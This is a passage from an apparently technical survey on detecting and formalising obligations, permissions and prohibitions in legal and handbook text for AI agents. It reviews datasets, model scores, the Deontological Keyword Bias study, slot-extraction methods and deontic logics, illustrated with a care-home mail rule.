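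Their basic network processed one sentence at a time, in both directions. It reached a macro F1 of 0.70. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. They then added attention, a mechanism that gives each word a learned weight. Modals, negations and list markers got the highest weights, and macro F1 rose to 0.74. In the final design, one network condensed each sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network processed those lists for the whole section. This raised macro F1 to 0.89.

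Performance improved most on list items. F1 for prohibitions in lists rose from 0.43 to 0.82, although the test set had only 19 such prohibitions. Giving the network up to 150 words on either side of the sentence hadn't helped overall, so nearby text alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. List context matters in handbooks too, where a page may say "Staff may not:" and list "open a resident's mail" underneath. A detector that judges each line separately could store the item as an instruction to open the mail.

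### The same clause for tenant and landlord

"Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. A system that gives each sentence one label can't record both. To deal with this, *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduced LexDeMod, a dataset of 7,092 labelled sentences from 23 leases. Annotators judged each sentence from the position of one named party, and a sentence that mentioned both parties appeared twice. They could choose obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation, no entitlement or none of these.

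The best model was RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT. It reached a macro F1 of 78% with a marker at the start of the sentence to indicate the party, and 58% without the marker. A rule-based program had a precision of 80% but a recall of 47%. Its recall was low partly because the wording varies. Phrases without a modal verb, such as "agrees to", made up 45% of the distinct expressions that annotators marked and a fifth of all occurrences.

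Prohibitions were among the hardest types to detect. RoBERTa-large scored 67% on them, compared with 89% on permissions, which leases mostly express with a plain "may". Sancheti and colleagues suggest that negation elsewhere in the sentence, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may", makes prohibitions harder to detect. Annotators also agreed less on prohibitions (0.44) than on obligations (0.82), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Under one disputed sentence, nobody could change the final building plans without the written approval of both landlord and tenant. One annotator called this a prohibition on the landlord, and another chose "none". The researchers sided with "none", but the other reading seems just as defensible, since the landlord can't change the plans without the tenant's approval. A model can therefore lose points on such a sentence without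 having misunderstood it.

The care-home sentence also mentions two parties. It is a prohibition for staff, but for a resident it looks like an entitlement to have her mail left unopened. The assistant agent needs the prohibition label if it counts as staff. LexDeMod leaves out sentences that don't mention a party, so it would not include the handbook's sentence if it said only "Letters must stay sealed".

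Scores also fell on other kinds of contract. The model trained on leases reached 69% on rental agreements and 48% on employment contracts, partly because "employee" and "employer" hadn't appeared as parties in training. When the researchers trained the model with random placeholders instead of the parties' names, its score on employment contracts rose to 65%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A designer can now describe the task to a language model in a prompt, with or without a few examples, or train the model further on labelled sentences (fine-tuning). In tests by Koniaris and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with five examples found 246 of the 263 reporting duties but also wrongly marked 137 sentences that state none. Fine-tuning removed most of those errors and brought the model level with the far smaller Legal-BERT. The difference between their F1 scores, 0.891 and 0.883, was not statistically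 significant.

Results on financial rules are similar. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) reports F1 scores for sorting sentences into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and recommendations. Legal-BERT scored 84.6%, GPT-4o with five examples 88.1%, and the paper's own system 92.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

A classifier that scores well on one kind of text may do poorly on another. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a language model to classify the rules of the Asian Institute of Technology with 86.9% accuracy. (About 70% of the rules were obligations, so labeling every rule an obligation would already be about 70% accurate.) On 200 lease clauses from LexDeMod, the system's macro F1 dropped from 0.81 to 0.37, and its F1 for permissions was 0.04. The paper attributes the drop to the vocabulary of leases, which use "shall be entitled to"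 where a university would write "may". Some of the drop could also come from the labels, since LexDeMod has a separate one for entitlements and *PolicyKG* doesn't.

Kaewsawee and colleagues also corrected the labels of twelve rules in their gold standard that had been wrongly labelled as permissions. Two of these rules contained "may not" and were prohibitions. The care home's sentence could easily be mislabelled in the same way, and training or scoring a system on that label would then count the error as correct.

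Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *DOCKET* (2026) describes using the small model gpt-5-mini to extract obligations, permissions and prohibitions from about 40,000 American rule documents. The whole run cost $67.60, less than a fifth of a cent per document. Checking the output costs more, although a manager could probably do it in a day for one care home's handbook.

### The Deontological Keyword Bias study

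Language models may rely too heavily on modals. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, argue that models judge ordinary sentences to express obligations merely because they contain a word like "must". They used GPT-4 to prepare versions of sentences from existing ethics datasets with and without "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". One dataset contains everyday sentences, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", which has another version with "ought to". A second dataset adds a role, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. Each dataset had 445 items, though an appendix gives 440 for the everyday sentences.

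The main prompt told the model to decide whether a sentence is "deontic", considering its context and meaning, and to answer 1 or 0. GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic when they had no modal and 98% when they had one. The share rose from 1% to 86% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0% to 54% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also asked 100 people with a university education to rate sentences with and without "must". They compared the average ratings with GPT-4o's, on a scale that their results table gives as 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation):

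| Sentences | Rated by | Without a modal | With a modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | People | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| Everyday | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| With a role | People | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| With a role | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 4.95 |

Park and colleagues accept that a modal should make some difference, since it does for people. They reserve the word "bias" for cases where a model finds an obligation and people don't.

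### Recognising a norm statement and accepting its norm

The main prompt is a poor test of that claim. "Deontic" describes what a sentence means, and "I ought to put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake" is arguably deontic even if no parent has a duty to do so. (It could also be teleological, if the aim is to help her recover from the run.) A model's answer of 1 classifies the sentence but doesn't imply that anyone has a duty. This is von Wright's distinction between a norm-formulation and a norm.

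A detector needs to distinguish whether a sentence states an obligation from whether anyone is actually obliged. Suppose a visitor tells the care-home agent, "You must give me Mrs Hale's letters." The detector should mark the sentence because it states an obligation, and the agent should refuse because the visitor has no authority to impose one. If the detector dropped the sentence because nobody is obliged, the agent would have no record of the demand to refuse or report. By this standard, GPT-4o may be mostly correct when it labels 98% of everyday sentences containing a negated modal as deontic, since a negated modal such as "must not" is a standard way to state a prohibition.

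Two other prompts in the study are better tests of bias. One asks whether the sentence "is an obligation", and models still said yes more often when a modal was present, though they could still take the question to be about what the sentence states. The strictest prompt asks whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone-8B then said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal, which suggests that they can tell a strong word from a binding rule. Other models still said yes more often when a modal was present. The answer that "I must play with the boy's cars" mandates compliance in all cases is hard to defend, so the charge of bias holds for those models. However, the prompt is too strict for detection because it would exclude the rule about mail, which has an exception.

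Only part of the comparison with people is valid. People answered the question "Does the context of the sentence imply an obligation?", which directs attention to the situation and away from the wording, so their ratings aren't comparable with verdicts on whether a sentence is "deontic". The scales also seem to have differed. According to an appendix, people rated from 1 to 5, but GPT-4o's averages of 0.10 and 0.30 are impossible on that scale. The study treats everyday sentences with "must" as examples without an obligation, but people's average rating for them, 3.33, is above the midpoint of either scale, so participants leaned slightly towards seeing one.

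Adding a modal to an everyday sentence changed people's ratings by 1.43 points and GPT-4o's by 4.80. A one-point difference in scales is far too small to explain that gap. GPT-4o's ratings also hardly varied from one "must" sentence to another, while people's varied a lot, though some of that variation was between people. It looks as if the modal determined GPT-4o's ratings, while people treated it as one clue among several.

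Sentences without a modal may be the bigger problem for extraction. People rated sentences like the one about the technician 3.11 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 0.30. A handbook line such as "The night nurse locks the medicine cupboard at ten" states a duty in the same way, and a detector that behaved like GPT-4o would probably miss it. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem under the main prompt. It classified 98% of the role sentences as deontic even though they had no modal.

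The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from fulfilling an obligation, such as a volunteer who has promised to help at a food bank and then has a family emergency. They asked the models whether the person must still comply. Adding modals changed the models' answers little and in no consistent direction. So the models' sensitivity to "must" when classifying a sentence didn't carry over to their judgments about what someone has to do.

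The proposed remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt and ask the model to explain its reasoning. GPT-4o had a lower baseline in this part of the study, where it labeled 62% of the everyday sentences with modals obligatory. Four examples reduced that to 6%, and four examples with a request for reasoning reduced it to 8%, so GPT-4o's improvement came from the examples. Reasoning helped other models more. The average over six models fell from 88% to 41% with examples and to 28% with both. Asking for reasoning without examples was unreliable, and GPT-4o-mini still labeled at least 94% of the everyday sentences obligatory.

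The examples also change the task. One labels "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" as not an obligation. That may be right if only moral and legal duties count, but the sentence states a norm of etiquette. A detector with these examples in its prompt might well discard "Staff should say good morning" too.

All the models in the study are now old. They include GPT-4o, accessed in May 2025, and the open models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. There seems to be no published replication with newer models. The most closely related work is *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed. It finds that language models use "must", "should" and "have to" less often than people do, but this concerns what models write. A model could avoid "must" in its own text and still overreact to it in someone else's. A replication could avoid the ambiguity by separately asking people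 and models, for every sentence, whether it says that someone has an obligation and whether anyone actually has one.

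## Identifying who must do what, when, and with what exceptions

Once a system has found a norm statement, it has to work out who must do what, by when and with what exceptions. Most systems give every norm the same set of slots and fill them from the sentence. An agent about to open an envelope can then look up the prohibitions on opening things and check their exceptions.

### The slots of a norm

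The table lists the slot values for the care-home rule and a second invented sentence, "A carer who finds a torn parcel must report it to the manager by the end of the shift, or receive a written warning."

| Slot | Rule about mail | Rule about parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | staff | a carer |
| Deontic category | prohibition | obligation |
| Action | open | report |
| Object | a resident's mail | the torn parcel |
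| Beneficiary | the resident | probably whoever is expecting the parcel |
| Condition | none, apart from whose mail it is | the carer has found a torn parcel |
| Exception | the resident asks staff to open it | none |
| Deadline | none | the end of the shift |
| Consequence of violation | none in this sentence | a written warning |

Neither sentence identifies anyone as its beneficiary. The manager in the second only receives the report. In *Populating Legal Ontologies using Semantic Role Labeling*, Humphreys, Boella and colleagues (2020) put every party other than the bearer into a single slot and concluded that they still needed a way to distinguish beneficiaries from the other parties. A slot can also be empty because the information is elsewhere, for example in a handbook's chapter on discipline.

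Systems use different slots, and sometimes the same name for different things. *GaiusT* (Zeni, Kiyavitskaya and colleagues) uses "object" for the act that a norm regulates, while *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts* (Gao and Singh, 2014) uses it for the party to whom the bearer is accountable. In the rule about mail, the object would be the opening of the mail under *GaiusT*'s definition and the resident under Gao and Singh's. The table above uses "object" for the mail itself. Anyone who combines the output of several systems has to reconcile these differences first.

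### Reading the slots off a parse

One classical technique starts with a dependency parse, in which each grammatical link between two words has a label. In the care-home sentence, almost everything depends on "open", which fills the action slot. Hand-written rules then turn the other links into slots:

| Link | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff" to "open" | subject | bearer |
| "may" to "open" | auxiliary | permission |
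| "not" to "open" | negation | changes the permission to a prohibition |
| "mail" to "open" | direct object | object |
| "resident's" to "mail" | possessive | beneficiary, as a guess |
| "asks" to "open" | adverbial clause with "unless" | exception |

*Extracting Formal Models from Normative Texts* (Camilleri, Gruzitis and Schneider, 2017) applies rules of this kind to the output of the general-purpose Stanford Parser. If a sentence contains signs of several deontic categories, obligation overrides permission, and prohibition overrides both. "May" plus "not" therefore gives a prohibition, which is right for the rule about mail, but the method doesn't account for the other readings of "may not". Less certain rules of thumb cover the rest. For example, "liable" suggests an obligation, and a phrase with "week" or "month" probably belongs in the time slot.

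The grammatical subject isn't always the bearer. In "A resident's mail may not be opened by staff", the subject is the mail. Camilleri and colleagues convert passive sentences to active ones when they contain a "by" phrase. Humphreys and colleagues instead used semantic role labelling, which marks who does something and what they do it to, whatever the word order. In an EU sentence about objectives that "should be determined by the Member States themselves", their labeller identified the Member States as the agent, just as it did in the active version, so one rule can cover both forms.

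### Building a formula word by word

Categorial grammar, the other classical technique, produces a logical formula directly. Each word has a meaning and a category, which determines what the word can combine with. A word of category `X/Y` combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and a word of category `X\Y` combines with a Y on its left to form an X. S stands for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase. A verb phrase such as "open mail" combines with a subject on its left to form a sentence, so its category is `S\NP`, or VP for short. In the meanings below, λ marks a gap that another phrase will fill, and P stands for permission.

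| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| staff | `NP` | staff |
| may | `VP/VP` | λp. λx. P(p(x)) |
| not | `(VP/VP)\(VP/VP)` | λm. λp. λx. not m(p)(x) |
| open | `VP/NP` | λy. λx. open(x, y) |
| mail | `NP` | mail |

"Staff may not open mail" then takes four steps:

1. "Open" combines with "mail" on its right to form a VP: λx. open(x, mail).
2. "Not" combines with "may" on its left to form a VP/VP: λp. λx. not P(p(x)).
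3. "May not" combines with "open mail" to form a VP: λx. not P(open(x, mail)).
4. That verb phrase combines with "staff" on its left to form an S: not P(open(staff, mail)).

The result is a prohibition only because of the entry for "not". If "not" has the category `VP/VP` and combines with "open mail" before "may" does, the formula is P(not open(staff, mail)), which only permits staff to leave the mail unopened. The grammar allows both derivations, so a designer or a statistical model has to choose between them.

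For brevity, the derivation treats "staff" and "mail" as names. A full formula would cover every member of staff and every item of a resident's mail. "Unless" would have the category `(S\S)/S`, because it takes one clause on its right and another on its left. The formula would therefore record exactly what the exception applies to, whereas a slot might contain only a string of words.

C&C, a parser for categorial grammar, and Boxer, which turns C&C's derivations into logical formulas, apply this method to general English. In *On natural language processing of laws*, Wyner, Bos and colleagues (2012) reviewed the automatic translation of laws into a form computers can reason with. C&C and Boxer were tried on UK citizenship law, the field in which Sergot and colleagues had written their rules by hand. The trial fell short because, as Humphreys and colleagues report, such systems work better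 on controlled English, a restricted form of the language, than on the constructions typical of legislation.

Long sentences are probably riskier for this method than for slot-filling rules, because a derivation has to fit every word into one formula, while dependency rules can still find the bearer when other parts of the parse are wrong. Rewriting the law in controlled English would help the parser, but Camilleri and colleagues point out that a person still has to do the rewriting.

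### Systems and their scores

Some of the earliest work matched word patterns instead of parsing sentences. In *Extracting Rights and Obligations from Regulations*, Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues (2007) used such patterns to mark rights, obligations and exceptions in the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, an American law on health insurance and medical records. For example, an actor such as "covered entity" followed by "may" signals a right. The program took about three seconds to mark some 140 rights and obligations in 33,788 words.

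One of its patterns grouped "must not" with "is not required" under "anti-obligation", a statement that an obligation does not exist. An agent that used this pattern could mistake a ban for an exemption. GaiusT, the fuller version of the system, lists "must not" and "may not" as signs of obligation, presumably meaning an obligation not to act.

Zeni and colleagues compared GaiusT with four experts on 77 sentences from two sections of the Privacy Rule. GaiusT had a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.85. The experts, scored against one another, reached an F1 of 0.86. However, a marked passage counted as correct even if it covered only most of the meaningful words. A person also has to link the constraints GaiusT marks to the right norms, which is an important part of slot-filling.

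They also asked 18 computer science students to mark up the same sections. The students took an hour on average when starting from scratch and 40 minutes when correcting GaiusT's output, and their F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.93. Some of that gain may come from the gold standard, because the researchers had reviewed the items that only GaiusT found and accepted the valid ones. The difference is still large, and for a care home it suggests having a program make the first draft and a person correct it.

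Gao and Singh had artificial agents in mind from the start. In the process they envisaged, two companies sign a contract, a tool extracts its norms, and a designer edits them into a specification for a multiagent system, where an agent represents each company. They sorted norms into six types:

- A practical commitment is a promise to bring something about, such as delivering goods.
- A dialectical commitment is a claim that something is true, such as that the seller owns the goods.
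- An authorisation allows an act, such as visiting a restricted factory.
- A power lets a party change the norms themselves, for example by cancelling an order.
- A prohibition forbids an act.
- A sanction is what a party faces for violating another norm.

A care home resident who asks staff to open a letter is exercising a power, because the request changes what the staff are permitted to do. The word "may" can express either a power or a permission, and Humphreys and colleagues found that confusing the two caused 36% of their system's errors in classifying norms.

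Gao and Singh trained a classifier on 868 hand-labelled sentences from manufacturing contracts. In cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, its F1 averaged 0.74 overall and 0.66 for prohibitions. On 99 new sentences the average was 0.84, but 87 of them were commitments and only three were prohibitions, so this higher score is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles rules like the one on mail. Gao and Singh had also removed sentences of more than 80 words, which the parser handled badly.

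Wyner and Peters took a more general approach to regulations in 2011. As Camilleri and colleagues describe it, their system used the Stanford Parser and other language tools to find rules and annotate them in the text. Camilleri and colleagues wanted a table that software could convert into a formal model of a contract, and then check for properties such as whether a party can meet a deadline. They wrote their extraction rules after studying the first ten sentences of each of four documents, and tested them on the next ten. F1 was 0.86 for a university's PhD regulations, 0.69 for an equipment rental agreement, 0.51 for GitHub's terms of service and 0.49 for Facebook's. Ten sentences per document is a very small test, and the scores cover only the subject, verb, object and deontic category, because the researchers considered conditions and times too unstructured to score.

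Humphreys and colleagues did score those slots, on an EU directive on data protection that they had not used to develop their rules:

| Slot | Exactly right | Partly right | Missed or in the wrong slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | 113 | 6 | 43 |
| Action | 46 | 113 | 42 |
| Condition | 30 | 41 | 51 |
| Time | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Exception | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Other parties | 13 | 15 | 94 |

The system found about 70% of the bearers exactly, but only four of the 31 exceptions. Many of the partial matches began or ended in the wrong place. That may not matter to a lawyer searching a database, who can read the whole sentence, but an agent that acts only on the extracted text could miss the words that limit the exception.

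None of these systems used a large language model, so their scores are better evidence of which slots are difficult to extract than of what is now possible.

### Missing bearers

"Taxes must be paid" does not name the bearer of the duty. A rule that takes the grammatical subject as the bearer gives the duty to the taxes. Camilleri and colleagues' program made this mistake with "The equipment shall be delivered to renter and returned to owner", which it turned into two obligations of the equipment. It also misidentified the bearer in an active sentence from Facebook's terms, "We require applications to respect your privacy". The program gave "we" a duty to require something, when the sentence places a duty on the applications to respect privacy.

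How often a legal text leaves out who bears a duty depends on the language and the drafter. Zeni and colleagues tested GaiusT on an Italian law about access to information technology for disabled people. Italian laws often state obligations in the plain present tense, and passive or impersonal verbs can hide who has the duty. In one provision, accessibility requirements "constitute" a ground for preferring a bid. In the English translation, the bodies buying the equipment "are obliged" to give preference to the most compliant bidder, so the translator added information that the program also needed. GaiusT's overall recall on the Italian text was 0.64.

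A care-home handbook might contain the rule "Mail must be left unopened until the resident asks for it", which doesn't say who must follow it. If the rule appears under the heading "Staff rules", a program could use staff as the default bearer. Without such a heading, it seems safer to leave the slot empty and ask the manager. A wrong bearer is harder to notice than an empty slot because the rule looks complete. Camilleri and colleagues also rank filling an empty slot as the least laborious kind of correction.

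### Lists, exceptions and pronouns

When list items share a modal and a bearer, a program has to copy both to each item. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues linked each item to the last marked phrase one level up, so an item under "Staff may not:" would inherit "Staff" and "may not". Humphreys and colleagues rewrote lists as ordinary sentences before parsing, and traced many of their errors in conditions, times and exceptions to this rewriting.

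Short lists inside a sentence cause trouble as well. From a duty to pay "all reasonable attorney and other fees", Camilleri and colleagues' program extracted a duty to "pay reasonable attorney". It split a ban on uploading "viruses or other malicious code" into two prohibitions joined by OR, which in their notation means a choice. On that reading, a user who uploads a virus still complies by not uploading other malicious code. The original sentence bans both:

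- F(*a* or *b*) = F(*a*) and F(*b*)

When the program splits a prohibition, it has to change "or" to "and". For example, "Staff may not open or read a resident's mail" becomes "Staff may not open a resident's mail, and staff may not read a resident's mail."

The program has to decide which verb an "unless" clause modifies. In "Staff must log every parcel and may not open it unless the resident asks," the clause modifies "open". If the parser attaches it to "log" instead, the resident's request cancels the duty to log the parcel, and the ban on opening it has no exception.

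Gao and Singh put clauses with "if" and "unless" into the same slot, the antecedent, which holds the circumstances in which a norm applies. Of the 50 antecedents they extracted from their labelled sentences, 49 were correct. Each clause has to keep its introductory word, though. Some of the norms they print omit "if" harmlessly, but if a program dropped "unless", the care-home rule would forbid staff to open a letter exactly when the resident had asked them to.

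They did not report how many conditions the tool missed. Their rules treat a sentence as unconditional if it has no "if" or "unless" clause, yet one of their own examples forbids a press release "without Sharp's prior consent". Exceptions often use other words. In Zeni and colleagues' word list, "only", "but", "except" and "without" each occur at least four times as often as "unless". Other phrases look like conditions but aren't. Humphreys and colleagues' system put a clause beginning "Irrespective of the rules of professional conduct" in the condition slot, although the phrase means those rules make no difference.

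A slot filled with a pronoun is unusable until the program identifies what the pronoun refers to. In the rule about mail, a program has to replace "them" with "staff" and complete "asks them to" as "asks them to open it". Camilleri and colleagues replaced "you" with "user" throughout, which works for terms of service because there are only two parties. Gao and Singh's tool extracted "its request" as the condition for a company's right to audit some information. The company is easy to identify in the full sentence, but not from the extracted phrase alone.

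### References to other clauses

If the handbook contained the rule "Staff may not open a resident's mail except as in (b) above", a parser could fill the exception slot with "as in (b) above", which only refers to the exception. To find the exception, a program has to know which (b) the writer meant, since most sections have one. GaiusT gives every clause a unique label based on its position, so (b) in paragraph 2 of section 5 becomes 5.2(b), and it changes the references to match.

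Finding cross-references is easier than following them. In one section of the Privacy Rule, the 2007 program marked 31 cross-references, while a manual analysis found 37. But the program recorded only five constraints on rights and obligations, compared with 54 by hand, largely because it counted only constraints that came from internal cross-references. Some references form loops, in which following them from one clause eventually leads back to it. Zeni and colleagues found no general way to resolve these loops, so GaiusT marks them for a person to decide case by case.

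Long chains of references also take people time to follow. *Explainability by design* (2025), an experimental study of people translating law into formal rules, lists chain length among the factors that affect the work.

A reference can also establish which rule takes priority. Humphreys and colleagues' system has slots for the higher and lower rule in sentences such as "Integration into the profession … shall be subject to Article 10". It filled none of these slots correctly on the data protection directive, but the directive contained only a few such sentences. References to other laws are harder still, and GaiusT's patterns for HIPAA omit them because their format was unpredictable. If a handbook forbade opening mail "except where the law allows it", a program would have no clause to look up.

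## Logics for obligation, permission and exceptions

Once a system has identified the parts of a norm, it needs a logic to work out what follows from them in a given case. The logic should draw the inferences that speakers accept and block those they reject. For example, if a carer must knock and wait, it should follow that the carer must knock. The logic should also give sensible answers after somebody has broken a rule or when two rules conflict. Violations and conflicts are routine in a care home, where staff open letters by mistake and a handbook can contain rules that nobody has checked against each other.

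### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL), a tidier version of von Wright's 1951 system, adds the operator O to ordinary logic and defines P(*p*) as not O(not *p*). Here *p* stands for a statement such as "the agent posts the letter", and → means "if … then". SDL has three principles of its own:

- If O(*p* → *q*) and O(*p*), then O(*q*).
- If O(*p*), then P(*p*).
- If *p* is a truth of logic, then O(*p*).

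The last principle makes it obligatory that the agent either posts the letter or doesn't. This is odd but mostly harmless. The encyclopedia article *Deontic Logic* describes the principle as a convenience that few people have defended on its merits.

In terms of possible worlds, O(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, meaning every world in which people meet all their obligations. P(*p*) is true if *p* holds in at least one acceptable world. SDL assumes that at least one acceptable world always exists, so O(*p*) implies P(*p*).

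SDL doesn't require the actual world to be acceptable, so "the agent ought to post the letter" and "the agent doesn't post it" can both be true. SDL can therefore describe a violation, but it offers little guidance on what to do next, because its obligations depend only on acceptable worlds, and Robin never double-parked in any of those.

Many objections to SDL concern inheritance, the rule that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. The rule holds in SDL because if *q* follows from *p*, then *p* → *q* is a truth of logic, so O(*p* → *q*) holds by the last principle. O(*p*) then implies O(*q*) by the first principle.

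### Ross's paradox

Alf Ross published the best-known objection to inheritance in 1941. Suppose the manager tells the agent to post Mrs Hale's letter:

1. O(post).
2. "The agent posts the letter" implies "the agent posts the letter or burns it".
3. By inheritance, O(post or burn).

If the agent passes the derived obligation to its planner as a separate goal, the planner may choose to burn the letter because the stove is nearer than the postbox. Burning the letter is still a violation in SDL, since O(post) still holds. But an agent that counted fulfilled obligations would credit itself with one out of two.

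Some philosophers defend SDL by appealing to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond literal meaning. Castañeda argued that nobody who knew that John ought to post a letter would say only that he ought to post it or burn it. The weaker sentence is misleading, but it can still be true. The inference "It's raining, so it's raining or snowing" is equally odd, but valid. This seems a good defence of SDL. However, a planner doesn't follow conversational conventions, so a designer still has to make it consider all the obligations together.

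The Good Samaritan paradox also depends on inheritance. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, SDL naturally represents this duty as O(help and robbed), which implies O(robbed). By the same reasoning, a duty to mop up tea that a resident has spilled implies that she ought to have spilled it, and an agent that took this literally might spill tea on purpose. Castañeda and others replied that the mistake lies in the formula, not in inheritance, because the duty to help is conditional on the robbery.

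Several logicians have dropped the inheritance rule. This makes extraction harder, because splitting a ban on opening or reading mail into two prohibitions relies on that rule to derive O(not open) from O(not open and not read). A designer who removes the rule needs a weaker one that still allows such inferences.

### Free choice permission

A visitor who hears "You may have tea or coffee" expects to be able to choose either drink. In SDL, P(tea or coffee) is true if the visitor has tea or coffee in some acceptable world. She might have only tea in every such world, so P(coffee) doesn't follow. An agent that relied on SDL would know that at least one of the drinks was permitted but not which, so it would have to ask before serving either.

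*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on both the free choice inference and Ross's, because SDL conflicts with intuition on each. The free choice inference is invalid in SDL although people find it plausible, while Ross's is valid although people find it doubtful.

The obvious repair is to add a rule that P(*p* or *q*) implies both P(*p*) and P(*q*). But it has a disastrous consequence:

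1. The agent must sort the post, so O(sort).
2. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so P(sort).
3. If the agent sorts the post, it sorts the post or opens Mrs Hale's letter, so P(sort or open).
4. By the new rule, P(open).

Any action could replace "open" in this argument, so an agent with one duty would be permitted to do anything, a result logicians call permission explosion. Applying the rule only to explicitly stated choices would block the third step, but *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) finds that this restriction isn't enough. In its example, free choice still permits a customer not to pay a bill that they are obliged to pay.

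*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes a guarded version of free choice permission, which permits an option only if no norm prohibits it. If a manager says "You may sort the post or open the parcels" and a rule forbids opening parcels, the agent may sort the post but not open the parcels. This is a cautious default, but it gives the wrong result if the manager meant to waive the rule.

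On the pragmatic view, "You may have tea or coffee" literally permits at least one of the drinks, so SDL is right about the literal meaning. Hearers infer that each drink is permitted because a speaker who meant only tea would have said so. A designer can accept this view and still give the agent the speaker's intended meaning by translating the sentence into two permissions, P(tea) and P(coffee), before applying any logic.

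### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation in four sentences. With *g* for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming", the natural translations are:

| Sentence | In SDL |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. | O(*g*) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(*g* → *t*) |
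| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | not *g* → O(not *t*) |
| He doesn't go. | not *g* |

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction:

1. O(*g*) and O(*g* → *t*) imply O(*t*).
2. "Not *g*" and "not *g* → O(not *t*)" imply O(not *t*).
3. O(*t*) implies P(*t*), which means that O(not *t*) is false.

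Translating the two conditionals in the same way doesn't help, because it makes one of them redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(not *g* → not *t*), it follows from O(*g*) by inheritance. If the second becomes *g* → O(*t*), it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go.

Suppose Jones is the assistant agent, the neighbours are another care home, and the agent can't go because its battery is flat. The agent would derive both a duty to announce its visit and a duty not to. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so it could also derive a duty to open everyone's letters. A program that stopped at its first conclusion would avoid this, but whether it announced the visit would depend on the order in which it read the rules.

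Pragmatics doesn't help SDL here, because the premises aren't misleading to say. According to *Deontic Logic*, almost everyone now agrees that SDL can't represent the third sentence faithfully. That sentence expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because somebody has violated another obligation. Handbooks contain many of these, such as rules about reporting an error or apologising for it.

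### Conditional obligation and input/output logic

Dyadic deontic logic adds a two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), which means "if *p*, it ought to be that *q*". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, it is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. Chisholm's sentences become O(*g*), O(*t* | *g*), O(not *t* | not *g*) and "not *g*". These are consistent because Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but doesn't tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home.

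It remains to determine what Jones should actually do. Logicians have considered two principles for getting from a conditional obligation to a plain one:

- Factual detachment: from *p* and O(*q* | *p*), infer O(*q*).
- Deontic detachment: from O(*p*) and O(*q* | *p*), infer O(*q*).

Using both factual and deontic detachment brings back the clash, since Jones would again have to tell his neighbours and not tell them. Deontic detachment is valid in Hansson's version, but on its own it never produces the duty that applies after a violation. Factual detachment does produce that duty, sometimes too readily. In Forrester's (1984) example, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to do it gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her.

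One compromise allows factual detachment only when *p* is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. This suits an agent fairly well. While Mrs Hale's envelope is sealed, the agent should leave it alone and not plan an apology. Once the envelope is torn, the duty to tell her applies. The designer has to specify which facts count as settled.

Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, starts from the idea that norms, like commands, may be neither true nor false. It represents each norm as a pair (condition, requirement). The facts are the input, and the output is the set of requirements whose conditions the facts satisfy, plus any that a chosen set of inference rules adds. Chisholm's norms become (always, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (not *g*, not *t*). When the input is "not *g*", the basic output is *g* and "not *t*", so Jones has failed in his duty to go and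 shouldn't announce a visit.

The results depend heavily on the choice of inference rules. If outputs can serve as new inputs, *g* produces *t* and the clash returns. If the rules allow weaker outputs, Ross's paradox returns. *Deontic Logic* also notes that it is unclear how to combine the system with logics of knowledge or agency, or how it would handle norms about norms.

### Defeasible deontic logic

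Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions by letting one rule override another. In the version by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, a set of norms consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which specifies the stronger rule when two rules have opposite conclusions. There are three kinds of rule:

- *a*, *b* ⇒O *c* means that if *a* and *b* hold, *c* is normally obligatory.
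- *a*, *b* ⇒P *c* means that if *a* and *b* hold, *c* is normally permitted.
- *a*, *b* ⤳ *c* is a defeater, which blocks an obligation not to do *c* but doesn't make *c* obligatory.

To prove O(*c*) from the rules, a program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds an obligation rule for *c* whose conditions all hold.
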